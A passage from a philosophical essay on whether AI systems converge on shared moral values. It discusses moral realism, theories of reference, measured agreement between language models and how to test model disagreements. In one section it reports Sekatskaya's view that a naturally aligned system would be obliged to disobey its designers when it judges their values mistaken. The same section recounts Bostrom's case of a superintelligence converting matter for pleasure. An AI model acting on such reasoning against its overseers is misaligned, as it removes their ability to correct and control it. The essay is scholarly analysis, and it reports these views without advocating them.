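4. The designers' goals are connected with other people's in the same way. The system therefore has to seek coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The third step is probably the weakest. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led their ancestors to reproduce, but few conclude that they ought to have as many children as possible. Petersen could reply that designers have goals and natural selection does not. Even so, a system could use its designers' intentions to learn what "paperclip" means without adopting their concern for everybody else. Petersen also mentions a coherent Caligula, Gibbard's example of someone who consistently aims to maximise suffering.

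Petersen puts the probability that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, except for systems whose goals are simple enough to specify completely. W and R don't seem to be such systems, because "welfare" and "deception" leave almost as much open as "paperclip" does. If each system had to consult everyone's goals to make these words precise, W might give honesty more weight and R might allow more exceptions. They might still not converge, since by stipulation reflection doesn't bring them together.

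### What moral discovery would lead to

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, uses "natural alignment" for cases in which an AI system comes to share our values without being forced to. This could happen if moral realism is true. Humans, AI systems and extraterrestrials would all accept a correct mathematical proof, and she thinks there is a decent chance that they would also agree about morality if moral truths are real in the same sense. She adds that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, since free agents can knowingly do wrong. Yet she also concludes that a naturally aligned system would depart from the values we give it only where those values are mistaken. That conclusion requires the system to be motivated to act on the moral truths it recognises, which her point about freedom doesn't guarantee.

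On her account, a system that found our values mistaken would be morally obliged to disobey us. Häggström recounts an extreme case from Bostrom. If the objectively correct morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence that followed it would convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very inefficient at this. Bostrom suggests letting such a system have almost all of the accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. Convergence on objective values would therefore be good for people only if those values favoured people, or if the system agreed to something like his compromise.

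In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand what is good and be motivated to pursue it. Their argument is mainly about people with superintelligent advisers, but it is also relevant to the AI systems themselves. They think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, though still far from certain. The correct morality would probably seem strange to most people. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate, people may avoid learning it, as some now avoid lectures about giving to charity. Otherwise, they may learn it and not act on it.

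They find even less reason to expect convergence if morality depends on what each person would prefer after reflection. Two people might both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Agreement now is little reassurance that people will agree later. People with different ideas of wellbeing all favour curing diseases, because health is useful for almost everything. But once technology lets them pursue their ideals separately, one might aim for undifferentiated bliss and another for a life full of satisfied ambitions.

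MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. If one group wanted a conventional utopia and another wanted as much total happiness as possible, the first could take the Milky Way and the second the other accessible galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. The groups would act compatibly without sharing beliefs or motives. W and R could likewise divide decisions between them so that both benefit. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) recommends planning for a similar outcome. It proposes an approach to AI safety that treats disagreement as permanent and gives up the "axiom of rational convergence", the assumption that well-informed and unbiased agents would eventually agree.

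Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures a system's final goal as a point that may move as the system reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a moderate number of resting places, each of which attracts the goals that start near it. The goals of W and R would then have come to rest in two of these places, and a designer's choice of starting point would matter a great deal.

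### W and R with complete knowledge

Most of these arguments assume shared reference. Suppose instead that reference is local, so that W's "right" refers to M and R's refers to C, and that both systems become omniscient. They would then have the same beliefs about both properties, but W would still choose option 1 and R would choose option 2, just as the Pebblesorters would keep sorting pebbles after learning everything about human ethics.

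Internalism wouldn't make the two systems converge. If judging an option right always made a system choose it, W would always choose options with M, and R would always choose options with C. They would still act against each other, even though both had perfect moral knowledge and always acted on it.

If two communities could use their moral words for different properties, as the realists Boyd and Williamson both allow, that is a problem for the claim that realism makes the orthogonality thesis false. Even if there are moral facts, intelligent agents learn them and moral beliefs motivate, agents whose moral words refer to different properties may still have opposed goals. The argument therefore needs a form of realism on which everyone's moral words refer to the same properties, perhaps because of reference magnetism or because the words' practical role fixes what they refer to.

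Shared reference wouldn't be enough for convergence either. Even if an engineer rewired W to believe, correctly, that option 1 is not right, W would still face Clarke-Doane's new open question and might choose option 1 anyway.

### Learning ethics from what moral words refer to

One unusual way for an AI system to seek moral knowledge would be to study an enormous record of how people use "right", find the property that regulates their use of the word, and conclude that this property makes actions right. Suppose Boyd's theory is correct and the property is D. Then the sentence "This action is right" is true if and only if the action has D, so an action is right if and only if it has D.

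The system would have drawn a moral conclusion from facts about language. In *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo give three arguments that this reasoning can't justify its conclusion, even if Boyd's theory is well supported.

People are strongly disposed not to accept that a property matters morally until they have checked. They might consider which actions are right and see whether those actions have the property, or they might ask directly whether it matters. A theory of what people mean by "right" has to take this disposition into account, and the reasoning above includes no such check. Hambly and Yeo compare the reasoner to someone who derives a theorem and then finds reason to think their coffee contained a drug that causes reasoning errors.

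The argument may also assume what it is supposed to establish. Suppose you see what look like zebras at a zoo, conclude that they are zebras, and infer that they aren't mules painted with stripes. Their appearance can't justify that last step, because you needed some reason to rule out painted mules before you could trust their appearance. Similarly, philosophers often support a theory of reference by showing that it makes widely accepted moral judgements true. They can't then use the theory as independent support for those judgements.

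Finally, the theory of reference may add nothing to the argument, because the moral judgements that support the theory also support the conclusion about D directly. Similarly, if you see a footballer kick the ball between the posts, you might infer that there has been a goal, and from this that a match is in progress. But the kick would be just as good evidence of a match if the referee had disallowed the goal.

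A system could avoid the problem of the painted mules by basing its case for Boyd's theory on words like "water" and "gold". If the theory worked for thousands of non-moral words, the system would have a reason to extend it to "right" without assuming any moral judgements. Hambly and Yeo accept that this objection applies only when moral judgements support the theory. The demand for a check would remain, for much the same reason that Sinhababu's patient shouldn't settle a moral question by learning which planet is home. Hambly and Yeo say the system could rely on an oracle that told it which theory of reference was correct, but only if the oracle had done the checking.

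One objection is that the system couldn't know which ways of checking are reliable without first knowing what moral words refer to. It would be like judging a darts player's technique without knowing which of two targets the player is aiming at. Hambly and Yeo reply that if the targets overlap and most overhand throws land in the overlap, overhand throwing is reliable whichever target the player has in mind. In 90 of the organisation's 100 decisions, the option with the most welfare is also one that R calls right. A method that reliably picked those options would be reliable whether "right" referred to M or C. But this wouldn't show whether to trust the method in the other ten decisions, where W and R need help.

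The method could even make their conflict worse. If reference is local and each system studies its own use of "right", W will discover that it has been talking about M, and R will discover that it has been talking about C. Each would take this to confirm its own moral theory.

### Measured convergence between models

Researchers can already measure how far existing models agree in their values. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". From these choices they calculated how much each model valued each outcome. The higher two models scored on a test of general knowledge, the more alike their values tended to be. The researchers suspect that the models converge because they learned from overlapping text.

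Those are preferences, and a model may prefer an outcome without judging it morally better. Agreement also does not show that the preferences are good. In the same study, GPT-4o's preferences weighted one Japanese life about as heavily as ten American lives.

Later studies of moral judgement give a mixed picture:

- *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes the ethical judgements of models from eight companies as broadly convergent, with an emphasis on fairness and on minimising harm.
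- Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes. Models from the same company tended to resemble each other, and companies differed. Larger models were further from a sample of Americans, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty.
- *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite trend on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21 per cent closer to human preferences. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger.
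- In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of leading models gave the same moral verdict about 91 per cent of the time, but the models and the human annotators differed in the moral grounds they gave.
- *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that values became more tightly clustered over successive releases of the GPT, Qwen and Llama models. Tuning concentrated each model's values further, but also shifted them, in directions that varied from model to model.

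Agreement in verdicts may also reveal little about motivation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models justified their choices with more advanced moral reasoning than those choices reflected.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tested ten leading models from nine companies on five moral concerns, and all ten gave sanctity the lowest score. If each model had picked its lowest concern at random, the chance of all ten picking the same one would be about 1 in 2 million, so chance is a poor explanation for the agreement. The models may have converged on a moral truth, but the agreement could also come from the text they learned from or the tastes of the people who tuned them.

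### How many witnesses?

Ten newspapers that reprint the same agency report don't give you ten independent reasons to believe it. A formula from survey statistics, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits to Leslie Kish, estimates how many independent witnesses a group of models is worth. If there are *n* models and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the number is

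*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

When the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and ten models count as ten. If *r* is 0.9, ten models count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1. Adding more models would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is also about 1.1.

The 0.9 figure is only an illustration. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, using questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better.

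| Group | Number of judges | Average correlation of errors | Independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Five small open models, each prompted in two ways (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models in the last row come from different companies and were right over 90 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. In Kohli's study, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on about 91 per cent of those. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time when they all agreed.

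Nobody can yet do this calculation for ethics. The formula requires the correlation between *errors*, and researchers can't identify errors without knowing the correct answers. The 91 per cent agreement on moral verdicts can't replace *r*, because models also agree when they are all correct. The other studies show only that leading models share many mistakes on questions with accepted answers, but there is no obvious reason why they would share fewer on moral questions. Similar internal representations don't indicate that models are correct either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that models' representations were more alike on problems they all failed (0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on problems they all solved (0.83).

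If models inherit the reference of "right" from the people who wrote their training text, learning from the same text makes them more likely to be talking about the same thing. But it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that what they say is true. If systems that had learned from entirely separate sources, like the simulated agents that never read human language, reached the same moral views, their agreement would be much stronger evidence. However, it would be harder to show that their signals meant "right" and "wrong" at all.

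An experiment might avoid part of this difficulty. Researchers could remove as much moral opinion as possible from the training text, teach several models the word "right" from different sets of uncontroversial examples, and test whether the models came to agree on controversial cases as they became more capable. Agreement would be better evidence of moral discovery than anything measured so far, but the researchers could never remove every moral judgement, because ordinary descriptions of people's lives are full of them.

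## How to tell what two models disagree about

Language models often answer moral questions differently, but that doesn't show what they disagree about, or whether they disagree at all. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations, and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a manager about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50 per cent. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000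 of 300,000 requests, and most models diverged on over 70,000.

The researchers designed these requests to cause conflict, so the figures don't show how often models differ in ordinary use. The scores also measure what models did, which can differ from what they judged to be right. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology because of a separate safety filter, so the refusal isn't evidence of its moral views.

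Studies that ask for verdicts come closer to the case of W and R. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five leading models. Without extended reasoning, the models were unanimous on all but 21. Letting them reason first didn't reliably lead them to agree, and it created disagreement on a few scenarios where they had been unanimous.

The available answers can also exaggerate a difference between models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model must answer that the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. If one model answers "neither" and another answers "the other party", these count as different verdicts, although both answers mean that the poster is not at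 fault.

None of these studies was designed to test whether two models mean the same thing by "right". A researcher could test this in several steps.

### Repeating the question and fixing the facts

Some differences are only noise. Suppose two models hold the same moral view, and each gives its usual verdict 95 per cent of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise. If the researcher asks each question once, the models will differ on about 9.5 dilemmas in 100 (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095). Asking each question five times and taking each model's majority verdict reduces this to about 0.2 in 100.

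Asking a question repeatedly doesn't remove a bias that comes from its wording. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten leading models on 18 dilemmas, using more than 1.3 million calls. On a scale from −1 to 1, yes/no questions produced biases of up to 0.9, compared with 0.10 to 0.21 for questions that asked for graded answers. Researchers should therefore ask each question in several forms before concluding that two models differ.

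The next step is to ask what each model assumes about the options and their consequences. Two models might split on the manager's request because only one of them thinks a saving of 50 per cent is realistic. The researcher then specifies these facts in the dilemma and asks both models for a new verdict. If the verdicts now match, the models disagreed about a fact, like the two welfare-trackers with the misread figure. A model might ignore a stipulation it finds implausible, so the researcher should also ask it to state the stipulated facts and what follows from them.

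### Replacing the moral word

Chalmers proposes a *method of elimination* for finding out whether a dispute is verbal. The parties stop using the disputed word and its close relatives, and look for something they still disagree about. It has to be part of the original dispute, so that agreeing about it would lead them to agree about the original question. For example, two philosophers who argue about whether free will is compatible with determinism might stop saying "free will" and find that they still disagree about moral responsibility, in which case their dispute wasn't merely verbal. If they agree about how much responsibility people have, they were probably arguing only about how much of it the phrase "free will" requires.

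The method works well on one of the cases that Zhang and colleagues report. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. Other models judged whether this response complied with OpenAI's published specification. OpenAI's o3 judged that it complied, because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it didn't comply, because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Without the word "accurate", both could accept that the response contains no falsehoods and omits two established theories. The remaining question would be whether the specification should forbid such omissions, which OpenAI can decide.

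People also agree more readily about descriptions than about what to do. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 dilemmas. Their agreement was between 0.32 and 0.36 on which action was preferable, but 0.92 on what would benefit the person described, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, an answer about what would benefit the person doesn't settle which action is preferable.

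Looking only for ambiguous words can miss disagreements. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) studied conversations in which people seem to agree but have understood something differently. Participants in real meetings confirmed 116 such disagreements, of which only 18 per cent were about definitions. Most concerned criteria, scope, presuppositions or procedure. Two models could likewise define "harm" in the same words but disagree about whether it includes harm to people who consented.

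Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, tried to detect disagreements about meaning automatically. They gave nine models 250 statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, each with a Wikipedia summary, and asked whether the statements were true. The models rejected about a quarter of them. Another model then read the explanations and classified about 40 per cent of the rejections as disagreements about meaning. In one case, a model rejected the statement that chocolate is "made from" sugar, on the grounds that sugar is added to chocolate and is not its main ingredient.

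Allen and Groth warn that no humans checked these classifications. They also compared models with a database, not with each other. Their method would be harder to apply to moral words, because the classifying model would have to decide whether two models that apply "right" to different things mean different things by it, and philosophers disagree about that.

Chalmers's method has a similar limit. He imagines a Kantian and a consequentialist who agree on all the non-moral facts. Like W and R, they could move the argument from "right" to "ought", but without moral words they couldn't state their disagreement. Chalmers doesn't conclude that their disagreement is merely verbal. If a language's only predicate were "tall", its speakers couldn't state any part of a dispute about who is tall without using that word, but the dispute could still be real. He calls such disputes *bedrock* disputes and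 thinks that few words give rise to them. His candidates include "ought" and "conscious" but not "car".

He has no foolproof way of identifying a bedrock dispute. He notes that some subjectivists would call a moral dispute verbal if the parties agreed on everything else, whereas expressivists would probably call it bedrock. So if two models no longer disagree about anything once the moral words are removed, they may have meant different things by those words, or they may have a disagreement too basic to put in other terms.

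### Varying one property at a time

A model's explanation of its verdicts may not describe what determines them, so the researcher should also vary the dilemmas and see whether the verdicts change. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) collected 3,780 responses to versions of the trolley problem that differed in features such as kinship, species and bribery.

The researcher could start with the choice between options 1 and 2, raising option 1's welfare total from 50 to 100 and then to 1,000. W calls option 1 right every time, and R never does. Two other models might both respond to welfare and constraints, and differ only in how much weight they give to each, so that one starts calling option 1 right at 100 and the other only at 1,000. At 100 they give opposite verdicts, just as W and R do. But Boyd's explanation of disputes between moral theories, that the two sides are weighing parts of the same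 good, is much more plausible for this pair than for W and R.

These tests show what governs a model's use of "right", but not what the word refers to. Someone can accept every result and still think that a single deep property attracts the reference of both models' words.

### Correcting the models

A model's response to correction is evidence about whether it defers to anyone over the meaning of a word. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, distinguish four attitudes that speakers can take, and each suggests a different test for a model:

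| What settles the meaning of the word | Correction that should change the model's use of "right" |
|---|---|
| The speaker's own understanding | None |
| Common usage | Evidence about how most people use the word |
| An expert or official definition | A new definition from an authority that the model recognises |
| The nature of the thing itself | A discovery about what right actions have in common |

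Speakers who accept the same kind of authority on what a word means can still disagree about its meaning. A British man in America says that he is already wearing pants, and his partner tells him that those are underpants. Both follow common usage, but in different countries. De Brabanter and Leclercq call this a lower-order metasemantic disagreement. A higher-order one arises when the speakers recognise different kinds of authority. For example, one person says that a tomato is a fruit because botanists have found out what fruits are, and another says that it isn't because nobody calls it one.

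A shared definition could end some disputes between models but not others. If two models each relied on their own company's specification for the meaning of "harm", a joint definition would end the dispute. If only one relied on a specification, while the other treated harm as something still under investigation, a definition wouldn't settle the question for the second model.

Caution is needed because speakers may have false beliefs about how a word gets its meaning. De Brabanter and Leclercq distinguish such beliefs from philosophers' theories of meaning. Models may also change their answers for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* compared how models respond to good and bad nudges, using an index on which a score near 1 means that a model doesn't distinguish between the two. The models scored 1.58 on factual questions but only 1.04 on moral ones.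 GPT-4o did worse when allowed to reason at length, giving in to misleading appeals to moral authority 56 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 10 per cent.

### Making the models choose together

Finally, the researcher stops using moral words and gives the models a decision to make together, such as which of two replies a shared assistant should send. Separate decisions would be a weaker test of practical conflict, because both models' choices could be carried out.

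Each model should record its choice before it sees the other's. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models deliberate about Reddit dilemmas and reach a joint verdict, and its main finding was that the rules of the exchange influence the judgement. If one model gives way as soon as the other speaks, the joint verdict may reflect its compliance more than its values. Having the models carry out their choices in a simulated task would also help, since a model may describe one choice and make another.

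### An invented case

Suppose a researcher tests two models, A and B, on 100 dilemmas, and they give opposite verdicts on 20.

Eight of the differences disappear once both models have the same facts. In one case, A and B had made different assumptions about how long a shortage of medicine would last. The other 12 disappear only when the researcher replaces "right" with descriptions, such as how much welfare each option produces, whom it deceives and what it breaks. A and B then agree about these descriptions, but when they have to choose together, they still favour different options in 9 of the 12 dilemmas. In one of the 9, A would tell a small lie to prevent a family quarrel and B would not.

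In the other 3, they choose the same option. Suppose a donor asks whether it is right to give 5 per cent of a bonus to charity. A says no and B says yes, but both would choose to give 10 per cent.

The main positions agree that the 8 cases were disagreements about facts. They classify the other 12 as follows:

| Position | The 9 cases with different choices | The 3 cases with the same choice |
|---|---|---|
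| Both models refer to the same property | They have contradictory moral beliefs, and at least one is mistaken each time | The same, since choosing alike doesn't make a false belief true |
| They refer to different properties and still disagree | Both verdicts may be true, but the models disagree about something else, such as which standard should guide the choice | Both verdicts may be true, and they disagree only if something else depends on the word, such as who gets blamed |
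| They talk past each other | They have conflicting aims but don't disagree | The dispute is merely verbal |
| The disagreement is about what to do | They genuinely disagree | They don't disagree about this choice, but might disagree about blame or about other circumstances |

The same set of answers could therefore contain anywhere from 0 to 12 genuine moral disagreements, depending on which position is correct. Further testing of A and B might move a case from one column to the other, but it wouldn't show which row is correct.

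Two models, A and B, may seem to disagree about whether giving 5 per cent is right because A uses "right" for the best option and B uses it for any permissible one. The researcher can find out by asking both models whether giving 5 per cent is permissible and, separately, whether it is best. If A and B agree on both questions, even someone who thinks that moral words generally share a reference can accept that this dispute was verbal. The researcher should ask such questions before removing the moral vocabulary altogether, because otherwise a simple ambiguity could look like a fundamental dispute.

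The 80 dilemmas on which A and B gave the same verdict also need checking. Chalmers points out that agreement can be merely verbal, when two people accept the same sentence but understand it differently. If A tracked M and B tracked C, they would both call an option right whenever it produced the most welfare and broke no constraint. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) sorted 600 cases by whether AI agents reasoned similarly and whether they reached the same conclusion. The agents reached the same conclusion in 142 cases, but their reasoning diverged in 118 of those. Cases like these are worth checking for a difference in meaning, though divergent reasoning doesn't prove one, since people often accept the same conclusion for different reasons.

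### Votes and debates

Someone who consults several models might let the majority decide. If three models answer the same question independently and each is correct 70 per cent of the time, the majority is correct about 78 per cent of the time. This is a reason to trust the vote only if all three are answering the same question. If two models use "right" for M and the third uses it for C, counting their verdicts is like asking the two Oscars and a friend to vote on whether the liquid in a glass is water.

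A vote can still be a fair way to choose an option, because the models only have to understand the options in the same way. It would therefore be better to ask them which reply to send than which reply is right, and to treat the result as a decision, not as evidence of moral truth.

Debate also works best when the models are trying to answer the same question. It could have exposed the mistakes behind the 8 factual differences between A and B, because accurate figures mattered to both models. In the 9 cases where they choose differently, A's arguments from welfare might have no bearing on B's verdict, as with W and R. The judge would then be deciding which standard to apply, perhaps without realising it, and might report that one model had shown the other to be wrong.

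### Robinson's three solutions

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks what an AI system should do when the people affected by its decision disagree about morality. She begins with two easier cases. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about whether it is open. If Carla wants to go skiing on holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither of them is mistaken, and they need a compromise. It is less obvious how to handle a moral disagreement, and Robinson describes three kinds of solution:

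- A *moral solution* applies a moral theory or set of principles, preferably one that everyone accepts or would accept under fair conditions. It largely ignores the details of the disagreement.
- A *compromise solution* combines the conflicting views into a decision, for instance by voting.
- An *epistemic solution* treats the conflicting views as evidence of the moral truth. The system might assign a probability to each moral theory and choose the option with the highest expected moral value.

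We can apply the epistemic solution to W and R with one more invented number. Let *p* be the probability that W's theory is correct. If it is, choosing option 2 loses 4 units of welfare. If R's theory is correct, choosing option 1 breaks a constraint. Suppose that this is as bad as losing 20 units would be on W's theory. The expected loss is then 20 × (1 − *p*) from option 1 and 4 × *p* from option 2. Option 1 has the smaller expected loss only if *p* is greater than 5/6. If the two theories are equally likely, the expected losses are 10 and 2, so the system should choose option 2.

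This calculation needs a common scale for two very different theories, a familiar difficulty. It also needs a claim that *p* is the probability of. If W's "right" refers to M and R's refers to C, both theories may be true of what their own words refer to, so *p* cannot be the probability that one system rather than the other has the correct theory of rightness. A person who consults the systems can still ask what is right in the person's *own* sense of the word, and let *p* be the probability that this is M. But then W's verdict is evidence only if W's word refers to the same thing as the person's.

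Robinson uses "moral disagreement" only where people disagree about some moral fact, and she deliberately leaves open whether two people who each speak truly about their own culture's morality really disagree. She adds that if there are no facts about which moral theory is true, compromises may be the only solutions that make sense.

The 8 factual differences between A and B call for an epistemic solution. The 3 cases where they choose alike may need only a clearer question. In the other 9, the solution depends on which position is correct. If the models refer to the same property, their verdicts may be evidence about it. If they refer to different properties, someone has to find a compromise between their aims or choose one. But it isn't clear that anyone owes two models a compromise. Robinson's compromises are between people who will have to live with the decision. A company whose two advisory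 models disagree can ignore one without treating anybody unfairly, unless the models represent people with a claim to be heard.

People may also disagree about which kind of solution to use, and about how to settle that disagreement. Robinson observes that designers have to start somewhere, and recommends the choice with the least *moral risk*, which depends on how likely it is to be morally wrong and how much would be lost if it were. This doesn't favour any of the three solutions in general. In the family quarrel, an honest reply might upset someone, but a system that comes to lie routinely might do much greater harm. A designer could reasonably follow B for that reason without deciding whether A and B disagree.

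### Whether there is an answer key

Evaluators often score models against a list of correct answers. Suppose such a list matches both models on the 80 dilemmas where A and B gave the same verdict. It matches B on all 8 factual differences, because B had the facts right, and A on the other 12 differences. A scores 92 and B scores 88, which makes A look more ethical even though B made fewer factual mistakes. A's lead comes from the 12 dilemmas in which both models' verdicts may be true. If the list were based on B's use of "right", B would score 100 and A would score 80.

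LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark compares a model's answers with the truth, so building one for ethics assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know them. Many philosophers deny this. In practice, researchers often use people's opinions instead. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people from many countries whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. LaCroix and Luccioni object that a model's agreement with the players shows only that it matches what they say they would choose, not what a car ought to do. They add that philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories, not to have a correct answer.

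People's labels also vary. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, human annotators agreed with each other on 88 per cent of final labels, so a four-point difference between two models may depend on whose opinions became the majority label. Leading models can answer much more uniformly than people do. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), where models sided with a human majority of 52 to 74 per cent, 87 to 99 per cent of the models' choices were for that side.

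The objection is right that a benchmark needs more than a set of labels, but moral realism wouldn't be enough either. Boyd is a realist, yet on his theory W's and R's moral words could still refer to different properties, in which case each model would have its own list of correct answers. An evaluator who wants a single list has to assume that the models' moral words refer to the same properties, or specify whose word "right" the list is about.

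LaCroix and Luccioni add that benchmarking would fail even if there were moral truths, because the world contains endless rare situations that no set of examples can cover. This shows that a high score doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it doesn't show that the score is meaningless, since a driving test is useful even though it can't cover every road. LaCroix and Luccioni suggest that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, so that they have to say *whose* values they mean. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly recommends comparing models with the recorded variety of human values. Both approaches avoid the need for a set of correct moral answers, but they leave open which values a model ought to have.

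Another option is to evaluate the models' reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) uses more than 23,000 human-written criteria to assess how models reason about 1,000 moral scenarios. Such criteria can't be morally neutral, since somebody has to decide which considerations a good answer should mention. But people with opposed theories may agree that it should mention who gets hurt, who gets deceived and what the alternatives are. W and R could both identify all of these correctly and still give opposite verdicts on option 1.
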